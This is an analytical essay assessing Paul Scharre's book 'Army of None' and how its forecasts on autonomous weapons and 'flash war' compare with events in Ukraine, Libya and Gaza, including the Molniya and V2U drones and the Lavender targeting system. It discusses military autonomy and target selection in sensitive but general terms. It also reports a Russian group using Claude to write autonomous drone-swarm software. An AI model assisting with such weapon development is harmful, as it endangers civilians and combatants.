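# Paul Scharre's Army of None (2018): its forecasts about autonomous weapons and flash war, and how they have held up

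## The book, its author and its definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre asked how close the world's armed forces had come to such weapons, whether machines on opposing sides could turn a crisis into a "flash war" that nobody intended, and whether governments could agree on restraint. Much of the book is reporting based on interviews with weapons engineers, Pentagon officials and AI researchers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre's Washington think tank, summarizes his position on its page for the book (2018) as embracing the technology where it makes war more precise and humane, "but without surrendering human judgment".

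Scharre is a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 he was with a sniper team on an Afghan mountain when a girl of five or six circled them with two goats, reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, so shooting her would have been legal, but nobody on the team suggested it. Later, as a civilian analyst in the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, the first dedicated US policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review new uses of autonomy but not familiar systems, and it bans nothing. He joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2014. When he assesses the Pentagon's caution in chapters 4 to 6, he is partly assessing his own work, which he discloses.

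The introduction opens in a bunker outside Moscow on September 26, 1983. Soviet early-warning satellites reported an American missile launch, then four more, at the highest confidence level. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at even, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Petrov could draw on a sense of how a nuclear war would plausibly begin, which the satellites lacked. But he was guessing at even odds, so his being right is weak evidence for human judgment in general.

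### Who picks the target

In Chapter 2, Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task on its own. He separates three things that people often confuse: which task the machine performs, what role the human keeps, and how intelligent the machine is. In Chapter 3, he sorts weapons by the human's role in choosing and attacking targets.

A semiautonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has chosen. Scharre's example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radar signals. The pilot fires it at a particular known radar, and the missile steers itself to the target. Like a bullet, a HARM can't be recalled once fired, but this doesn't affect how it is classified. It stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, which is too short to search for a target.

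A supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, works this way in its most automatic setting. It fires on any radar track that fits rules the captain approved beforehand, while sailors keep a hand on a key that disables the launchers.

A fully autonomous weapon searches for, chooses and attacks targets with no human able to step in. The book's standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition: a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Harpy hunts radars, as the HARM does, but it can search for two and a half hours and cover 500 kilometers. The people who launch it decide that radars in an area should be destroyed, and the Harpy chooses which ones to attack. Scharre writes that it had already "crossed the line to full autonomy".

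A weapon doesn't need much intelligence to be autonomous by Scharre's definition, but it must be free to search for targets. The Harpy qualifies even though it only detects radar emissions, one of the simplest forms of target recognition. The American LRASM anti-ship missile can detour around threats and find the right ship in a group, but Scharre classes it as semiautonomous because a sailor chose the ship.

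That makes the difference between semiautonomous and fully autonomous weapons one of degree, and an example in chapter 7 shows how small it can be. A pilot can fire a salvo of British Brimstone missiles into a "kill box", where the missiles' software determines which missile hits which vehicle. Scharre still calls Brimstone semiautonomous because it cannot loiter, so the pilot must know that vehicles are there. He concedes that the same seeker and software would make it fully autonomous if its engine lasted longer. The classification therefore depends partly on endurance and partly on what the person launching the weapon knew, which cannot be determined from the wreckage.

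Officials defined autonomous weapons differently. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that the United States had owned a lethal autonomous weapon since 1945, the radar-guided Bat bomb. Under Scharre's definition the Bat was semiautonomous, because an aircrew had already found the target ship. The British military used "autonomous" only for machines with a human level of situational understanding. On that definition, Britain told a UN meeting in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist". British doctrine called the Phalanx ship gun "fully automated", while under Scharre's definition it was a supervised autonomous weapon.

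By Scharre's definitions, more than thirty nations had supervised autonomous weapons in 2018. They used them to defend ships, vehicles and bases, mostly against incoming rockets and missiles, with operators present. Sixteen countries had armed drones, which remained under human control. Israel had sold the Harpy, a fully autonomous loitering munition, to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China had reportedly copied it. Scharre knew of no other weapon of this kind in service. He wrote that if this was an arms race, it was "a strange kind of race", with most states hedging and perhaps waiting to start.

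### Why the human might go

The introduction gives three reasons why armed forces that would rather keep a person in charge might stop doing so. One is speed. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training center, told Scharre that cruise missiles arriving from several directions during a gun battle can overwhelm a ship's watch team of ten or twelve people. Aegis has an automatic setting for such attacks. Faster weapons on one side push the other side to automate its response.

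Another is jamming, which blocks a weapon's satellite navigation or its radio link to its operator. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally could not jam American drones, but a major military could. In a Carnegie Council talk on the book, Scharre noted that Russia was already doing so in Syria. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link will fly home, hit a preplanned target, or attack whatever it comes across.

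But only severe jamming would force that choice, as figures in chapter 4 show. Developers on CODE, a Pentagon research program on drones that hunt in groups, were told to count on a link of only 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem. A recognizable snapshot of a military vehicle takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, so even that link could carry one every two or three seconds, enough for a person to approve each target.

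The remaining pressure is fear that a rival will go first. Work said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, but added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Even a false rumor that a rival had such a weapon would be enough to create this pressure. Larry Schuette, research director at the Office of Naval Research, cited the US Navy as a precedent. It opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, then ordered it four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

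However, Scharre takes seriously the fact that the technology was decades old and hardly anyone had wanted it. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which was built to hunt Soviet ships on its own, but never fired it in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel, and if it found no target, the Navy had wasted an expensive missile. McGrath wanted a future missile to have a datalink. The problem of identifying merchant vessels remains with drones, but Scharre argues that they remove the objection about waste, because a drone that finds no target can fly home and hunt again.

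### Damage before a human can step in

In chapter 12, Scharre proposes measuring a weapon's risk by how much damage it can do before a human next has a chance to intervene. A semiautonomous weapon can usually complete one engagement in that time, a supervised weapon can keep firing until somebody reacts, and a fully autonomous weapon is limited only by its range, endurance, sensors and ammunition. Scharre asks the reader to imagine an Aegis ship with no crew aboard, on its most automatic setting, with the firing key turned to live, pointed toward an area without communications. When he raised the idea of an unsupervised Aegis with Captain Galluch, it was the only question in four hours that Galluch could not answer immediately.

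Scharre calls it a "red herring" to argue that people make mistakes too and that a machine which makes fewer should get the job, though he accepts most of the argument's premises. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He thinks well-written automatic rules would have prevented this. He also says in chapter 9 that fully autonomous systems are not necessarily more likely to fail. He is more concerned that the same failure can happen many times. When one officer misreads a screen, the next officer probably would not, but a software flaw is in every copy of the weapon, and each copy will repeat the error whenever the same conditions recur.

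To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 100 crews each take one shot a day, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. They average two bad shots a day, and ten or more happen on fewer than one day in 20,000. Now suppose 100 identical machines share a flaw that conditions trigger on one day in a hundred. They average one bad shot a day, half the human rate, but all 100 machines fire at the wrong target on the same day and none do on the other 99. This assumes each machine stops after a single shot.

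Scharre shows that a lower error rate does not settle the matter, but "red herring" still goes too far. A commander choosing between those two forces has reason to care about the average as well as the worst case. Where no human could react in time, the average may be most of what there is to compare.

In chapter 9, Scharre's example is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait detected an object diving toward it, which its computer labeled an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The object was a British Tornado jet coming in to land. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the codes to read it anyway. Outdated equipment also cut the crew off from the wider radar network. A 22-year-old lieutenant had seconds to decide and approved the shot, which killed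 Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams.

The Army responded by requiring human approval for shots at anti-radiation missiles and keeping launchers on standby. On April 2 another battery's system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between two Patriot radars. The commander took the launchers off standby, and because the system was still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, it immediately fired two interceptors. They found no missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

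The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was thus in semiautonomous operation, and the one that shot down the F/A-18 was in supervised operation. Both cases show how little a human may add at the moment of firing, since Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", but neither shows what happens without a human. What happened between the two shootdowns is better evidence for Scharre's measure. The Tornado error came from a weakness in how the Patriot classified targets, which testers had already seen but nobody had fixed. People noticed the loss and changed the settings across the force. If the more than sixty Patriot units in the invasion had been running unattended, any of them could have repeated the mistake whenever a friendly jet descended the same way with its signal off.

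The case also shows how much error rates depend on what is counted. Scharre reports that three of twelve Patriot engagements, or 25 percent, were friendly fire. One of the three was an American F-16 shooting at a Patriot radar, so Patriots hit friendly aircraft in two of the eleven engagements in which they fired. Those two are a tiny fraction of the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew.

### Testing a book of conditionals

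Scharre qualifies most of what he says about the future with "could", "may" or "if". In chapters 1 to 13, which contain the definitions, the survey of weapons and the core of the argument about risk, he gives no date or probability of his own for the arrival of autonomous weapons. The dates come from the people and documents he quotes. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, thought a machine could select enemy radars on its own "relatively soon". Work said in 2016 that it would become clear within 10 to 15 years, or by 2026 to 2031, when and where to delegate authority to machines.

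A conditional forecast fails only if the condition comes true and the predicted result does not follow. The claim about jamming can therefore be tested only in a war with heavy jamming, by looking at what the armies did with their weapons. Years of peace do not test the claim about flash war if opposing autonomous forces never meet in a crisis. The claim that accidents in complex weapons are inevitable is even harder to test, since no accident-free period can refute it. It is more useful to ask how often accidents happen and how far they spread.

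The other difficulty is that a maker's description is weak evidence of whether a weapon is autonomous. In 2007 an engineering magazine reported that a South Korean border sentry gun, the SGR-A1, had a fully automatic mode, but in 2010 its maker, Samsung, said the gun could not fire by itself. Scharre concluded that nobody could know without inspecting it. Lockheed Martin removed the word "autonomous" from its description of LRASM after critical press coverage, presumably without changing the missile.

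A fair test of Scharre's forecasts has to be strict enough that they could fail it. A case should count as full autonomy in combat only if a weapon attacked a target no person had picked, nobody could stop it, and the evidence is better than marketing material. A case should count as a flash war only if opposing machines reacted to one another and started or escalated the fighting before humans could stop them. A fast-moving war or a lone malfunction does not qualify. A government's decision should count as restraint only if it gave up a weapon it could build and had some reason to want.

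## Fully autonomous weapons: the forecasts and the record in Ukraine and Gaza

*Army of None* contains four forecasts that the wars since 2018 can test. One is that nations "will flip the switch, and quickly" once war begins. The US Navy's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor would be an example. Another is that jamming will push armed forces toward full autonomy, which may favor the weaker side.

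In chapter 21, Scharre forecasts that antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which attack people instead of radars or vehicles, will have low military value. He thinks the main reasons for removing the human, speed and lost communications, hardly apply to attacks on people. Infantry approaches much more slowly than a missile, so a sentry gun can wait for human approval with little disadvantage. And early in a war, when both sides are still fighting over communications, they will be targeting launchers, ships and radars rather than people.

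The remaining claim, in chapter 11, is that using the neural networks of 2018 for autonomous targeting would be "extremely irresponsible", which is more a judgment than a forecast. Such networks learn to recognize objects from examples, and researchers had shown that they could mistake meaningless patterns for familiar objects with near-total confidence.

### Software for the last stretch

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to heavy jamming, the condition for the book's forecast. The most common weapon at the front is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. The drone's link to the pilot tends to fail near the target, where jammers are close and the drone is flying low. Both armies responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the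 way, even if the link fails.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about the results. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the success rate rises from around 10 to 20 percent under manual control to around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, and that the number of drones needed per target falls from eight or nine to one or two. But some interviewees make the software, and a success meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The technology was also still rare. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

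In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against bomber bases deep inside Russia. Humans chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish its attack without a link to its operator, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes. By Scharre's definition, such a drone is a semiautonomous weapon, like the HARM missile, which also can't be recalled after launch. In Just Security in 2014, he had warned against any standard of human control so strict that every major military's homing munitions would fail it.

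Even terminal guidance is hard to verify from outside. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet loitering munition, said a Lancet had hit a fast-moving Ukrainian sea drone, and reports credited the Lancet's onboard AI with this kind of attack. For the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) asked Ukrainian specialists about the footage, and they thought the Lancet's maneuvers pointed to a human pilot steering it to the end.

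Armies also found an answer to jamming that needs no autonomy. A fiber-optic drone unspools a hair-thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian units began using these drones in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the range. But the pilot sees clear video until impact, which allows better human control than an ordinary radio-controlled drone does.

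### Drones without an operator

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone was fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone ... killed 3 civilians* (2026) lists the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that exploded at the gas station was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code that, they said, showed which kinds of targets it would attack.

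This is far better evidence than a manufacturer's description, although it comes from one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

The evidence about who chose the target gives less support to the "fully autonomous" label. Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, where the drone picks out an object, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) likewise reports that operators had directed it toward a specific target. This resembles the LRASM, a missile that finds its target ship within a group and that Scharre classes as semiautonomous. The Pentagon's definition also allows a semiautonomous weapon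 to attack a "discrete group of potential targets", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Molniya probably belongs on the border between semiautonomous and fully autonomous, and closer to fully autonomous if its operators did not know that there were propane tanks at the station.

The drone did not target the three people either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He argues that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim", and that blame is therefore hard to assign under laws that focus on human intent behind a particular attack. The same difficulty arises whenever someone launches a drone at a kind of object, however autonomy is defined.

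Two older cases come closer to a free search but rest on weaker evidence. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, to hunt retreating troops the year before. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in a particular attack or killed anyone while doing so. The drone's maker, STM, later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but no independent source confirmed this.

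Scharre discussed the Saker case in a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, "The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare". He noted that the claim was unverified but thought the technology certainly existed. Once software can follow a target that a human has selected, letting it look for targets itself requires only a small technical change, though the change is a large one morally and legally. He concluded that time to regulate such weapons was running out. The essay was more urgent in tone than the book.

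The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence described publicly in June 2025, is the strongest candidate for full autonomy in combat. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found enough computing power to recognize objects, but none of the communications parts that an operator would need. The drones flew through jammed areas, selected their own targets and used visual markings to stay in groups. Russia has continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties.

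Bondar doubts the Lancet footage. Another Russian firm, Kronshtadt, had advertised drone swarms since 2021, but she found no evidence that they were ever fielded. If the V2U does search an area and pick its own targets, it passes every part of the test for full autonomy, because nobody picked the target, nobody could stop the attack, and there is physical evidence. The first of these is in doubt. Wreckage can show that a drone had no radio, but it is harder to establish how much an operator specified before launch.

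The case in which humans made the fewest choices is also the least documented. On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported a test that Ukrainian forces had carried out about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. About ten drones cut their communication links, searched an area and attacked what they found, killing at least two Russian soldiers. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes the drones. The aviation site AVBrief repeated his account in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quoting him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". His company has not repeated the trial.

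If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, the drones were fully autonomous antipersonnel weapons, and people chose only the area. But *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons. The drones sent back no video, so the death count must depend on some other form of observation. Kokhanovskyy makes the drone and so has an interest in the claim, though he had less to gain from describing a two-year-old trial than from launching a product.

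### What "first" and "fully" mean

The New Scientist headline said that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers "for the first time". Whether that is true depends on what one counts. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-class munitions as weapons that can already select and engage targets under defined conditions, and calls autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality". If the Harpy counts as fully autonomous, as it does for Scharre, armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades. A machine's choice of target had also killed before, when a Patriot with its crew present shot down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The drones at Chasiv Yar may have been new in that they were looking for people with nobody supervising them.

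Analysts who agree on the facts still disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are in use, because they define autonomy differently. CSIS's study of Ukraine describes autonomy as "not yet present on the battlefield", but it counts only systems that can pursue goals independently in complex, unpredictable surroundings. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and decides how to strike. Yet in the next sentence they call the V2U fully autonomous, and they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims are consistent only if "fully autonomous" is a lower standard than "end-to-end". Scharre's standard is lower still, since even the Harpy meets it, so a finding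 that nobody has achieved end-to-end autonomy does not count against him.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, think it is a mistake to treat autonomy as a yes-or-no question. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), they argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that the question should be how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They add that the answer depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its technology. The Molniya supports their argument, because the same airframe, camera and computer could attack one marked object, any propane tank at one gas station or any vehicle in a district, depending on what somebody loaded before launch.

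But a spectrum is hard to write into a forecast or a law, because both need a dividing line. Scharre draws the line at whether the weapon is free to search for targets, which at least separates the Chasiv Yar drones from the Spiderweb drones.

### Gaza, where a human approved

The war in Gaza is a harder case for the book because the questionable decisions came before any weapon was launched. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and that at one point it had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

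The army approved Lavender for wide use after officers checked a sample of its output by hand and found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. He felt he had "zero added value as a human". Commanders limited how many civilians a strike could kill, and two of the officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the early weeks.

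The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. In both accounts a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on what that approval involved.

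Lavender and the Gospel are targeting decision-support systems, software that proposes targets to the people who order strikes. By Scharre's definitions, neither is an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn make the same distinction and place such software in a planning stage before any weapon is used. Bondar and Mande want to extend the legal definition to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but even that would exclude Lavender as long as an officer has to give approval.

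Some arithmetic shows how little that yes may be worth. If the officers' figures are right and apply to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the full list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check that a target is male would also miss nearly all of the errors, since a man whom the software has mistaken for a militant is still a man. (Not everyone on the list was attacked, and the officers said that the number changed constantly.)

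This is close to Scharre's worry in chapter 12 that a flaw shared by every copy of a machine will cause the same error repeatedly until somebody intervenes. In Gaza, somebody could intervene before every strike, so the risk was low by his measure. But that measure assumes people will use the chance to intervene, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had already shown how easily they can fail to. Scharre classifies weapons by whether a human chose the target, without considering how carefully. A weapon therefore counts as semiautonomous even if human approval is nominal, although the concern behind the definition is that a person should exercise judgment about killing.

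That is a gap in the scheme, but it does not make Lavender an early autonomous weapon. People decided to accept a 10 percent error rate, to review targets in seconds and to tolerate many civilian deaths per strike, and they could have decided otherwise with the same software. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered any of those decisions.

### How the forecasts fared

Scharre was wrong about "quickly". More than three years of full-scale war passed before the V2U became publicly known, and nearly five years in, human pilots still fly most drones. Both sides had a reason to automate, since a typical FPV mission takes three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande. Ukraine, by Kokhanovskyy's account, had working autonomous drones in 2024 but did not use them. The image of a switch is misleading because for most of the war there was no finished capability to turn on. Recognition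 software was unreliable outside narrow conditions and had to be built, trained and retrained.

The direction of the forecast looks better. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a Russian group's use of its Claude models to write software for a fully autonomous swarm of FPV drones (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026; The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The case shows demand for such weapons but doesn't show that the group had a working one.

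Scharre correctly forecast that jamming would push militaries toward full autonomy, but he overstated how far they would go. Both armies in Ukraine responded to jamming with large-scale use of terminal guidance and with fiber-optic cable, and they made only a few types of drone fully autonomous. They mostly needed a way to hit a target chosen by a human even if the radio link failed, and terminal guidance and cable provided it inexpensively. However, cable has a limited range, and terminal guidance needs a link until somebody has picked the target. The pressure Scharre described therefore remains for strikes far behind the front under heavy jamming, and the V2U and the Molniya are responses to it.

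A shortage of trained people was another pressure toward autonomy, one not among the three reasons in Scharre's introduction. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders wanted autonomy chiefly to spare soldiers they could not replace, and that troops could learn to use a self-guiding drone in as little as half an hour. The Institute for the Study of War reported similar motives behind Russian work on AI for drone swarms. Because Ukraine has fewer soldiers, this shortage is the best argument that autonomy helps the weaker side, but the record so far does not show such an advantage. Russia, the stronger side, fielded the V2U, and the parts are available to almost anyone. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but can be bought through resale markets.

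Scharre's reasoning about antipersonnel weapons has held up poorly, though his conclusion may still be right. He expected that armed forces struggling with jammed communications would be targeting large equipment. In Ukraine, FPV pilots hunt individual soldiers every day in some of the heaviest jamming any army has faced. A drone that could do this unaided would have some military value, because it would save pilots and get past the jamming. But the only reported trial of such a weapon killed about two people with ten drones and led to no known deployment. Five drones per death is no better than the low end of what CSIS reported for manual flying, although one trial is too small to say much and the drones may have hit other things. Nobody has yet used antipersonnel autonomous weapons enough to show their military value.

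Later events cannot refute Scharre's judgment about the networks of 2018, but they bear on whether his worry was sound. CSIS found that recognition software needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, which is the kind of fragility he had in mind. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are weaker support than they seem, because the drone hit a building on the way to its target, which looks like a failure to steer rather than to recognize. A pilot watching the camera might have pulled up or called off the attack, so sending such a drone into a city with nobody able to stop it was irresponsible even if its neural network could tell a propane tank from everything else.

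## Flash war: the argument, the objections and the evidence

Scharre's flash-war argument, in chapters 13, 14 and 18, is about what happens when two sides' weapons react to each other, unlike his forecasts about jamming and target selection, which are about what one side's weapons can do. He takes the idea of a flash war from the stock market, where trading programs have caused a collapse that none of their owners wanted.

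### The flash crash and the $23 million book

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and US shares briefly lost $1 trillion in value, as CNN Money (2010) reported. Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index) worth about $4.1 billion in total. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute. It had no instructions about price or how long the sale should take.

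High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, summarizes the report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then recovered, although some shares had traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

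The exchange's owner disputed the emphasis on one seller. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini trading, and less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program was designed to keep its sales near 9 percent of trading volume, however high volume rose. But the regulators' numbers support part of the objection. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and the other 40,000 in the next seven minutes or so, at about twice the pace, while prices were recovering. The program's selling therefore can't explain the crash alone; other traders' behavior mattered too. Scharre agrees, writing that the same program might have done no harm on another day.

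Scharre distinguishes the flash crash from the 2012 failure of Knight Capital, a large trading firm. Knight's new software did not register that its trades had gone through, so it kept repeating them, and the firm had built no way to switch it off. In 45 minutes the software made four million trades and lost $460 million, more than the firm's entire assets. Knight's failure involved one runaway program, like the unsupervised Aegis ship of chapter 12, and most of the damage fell on the program's owner. The flash crash is a closer parallel to a flash war.

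The simplest case of two programs interacting is a price war on Amazon. One bookseller's software set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Multiplying the two gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed and it dropped to $134.97. If it had also started near $135, the climb took about 51 days.

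A loop like this escalates only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. At 1 the prices would have held steady, and below 1 they would have fallen every day. Because the first seller undercut the second by so little, any markup above 0.17 percent by the second was enough to make prices climb. The military equivalent would be two sets of rules under which each side answers an attack with a slightly larger one, and neither set would have to look reckless to the people who wrote it.

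The flash crash also had a threshold. Without any other trading, a program that sells 9 percent of recent volume can keep up its pace only if each contract it sells changes hands about eleven times within the next minute. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth could keep that loop going, but a few buyers who held on to their contracts would have broken it.

### From markets to weapons

Scharre does not set the argument out formally, but it depends on five premises:

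1. Rival states field linked weapons that may fire without human approval.
2. Neither side can foresee how its weapons' rules will interact with the other side's.
3. The exchange moves too fast for people to control.
4. War has no referee who can halt both sides.
5. Leaders cannot undo the damage afterward.

The links between weapons matter because an isolated drone can do only limited damage. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, described to Scharre two autonomous patrols along the border between India and Pakistan. Each is allowed to fire in self-defense, and each is connected to other systems with their own permissions. She worried much more about such networks than about any single weapon.

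It is also plausible that neither side could foresee how their autonomous systems would interact. Trading firms test their software on real market data before using it and still have accidents. Armed forces can't test against an enemy's software, because the enemy keeps it secret. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scharre that people are poor at predicting systems in which each action causes a counterreaction.

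The premise about speed is the most disputed. Bradford Tousley, who ran the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called automated trading a "great analogy" but was not worried about a flash war. He said that even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, which should give people time to respond. He made exceptions for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where things can go wrong within milliseconds.

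Tousley was right about the physics, but the comparison with markets is less reassuring than he suggested. Individual trades took a fraction of a second, but the flash crash took more than 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the halt, which is not much shorter than his missile's flight. An automatic safeguard stopped the crash. The Amazon price war lasted for weeks because the booksellers weren't watching. People can lose control of a slow process if they don't understand it or aren't watching it. Officers in a military crisis, however, would be watching closely.

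Scharre largely accepts Tousley's point. At the end of chapter 14 he writes that a physical war spiraling out of control in seconds "seems unlikely", and that accidents with autonomous weapons would probably unfold over minutes and hours. But he calls a flash cyberwar "a real possibility", because a computer network could counterattack automatically as soon as it detected an intrusion. Bob Work was willing to let machines make some cyber counterattacks, though he admitted that one might disable the wrong system and crash an airplane. Tousley wanted autonomy only for cyberdefense.

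The book's forecast is therefore narrower than the version that later spread through writing on AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how attacks and counterattacks could escalate too fast for humans to interrupt if several nations automate their defenses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in general. Neither passage distinguishes missiles from malware, although Scharre's estimate of the danger depends on that distinction.

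Markets have a referee that can halt trading, but no institution can halt two armies in the same way. After 2010 the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading for five minutes if a price stays outside a set band for more than 15 seconds. These paused trading more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015. Work thought human operators could act as the circuit breaker in war by shutting down a malfunctioning swarm, but Scharre replies that the swarm might be out of contact, or its fault might stop it from accepting the command.

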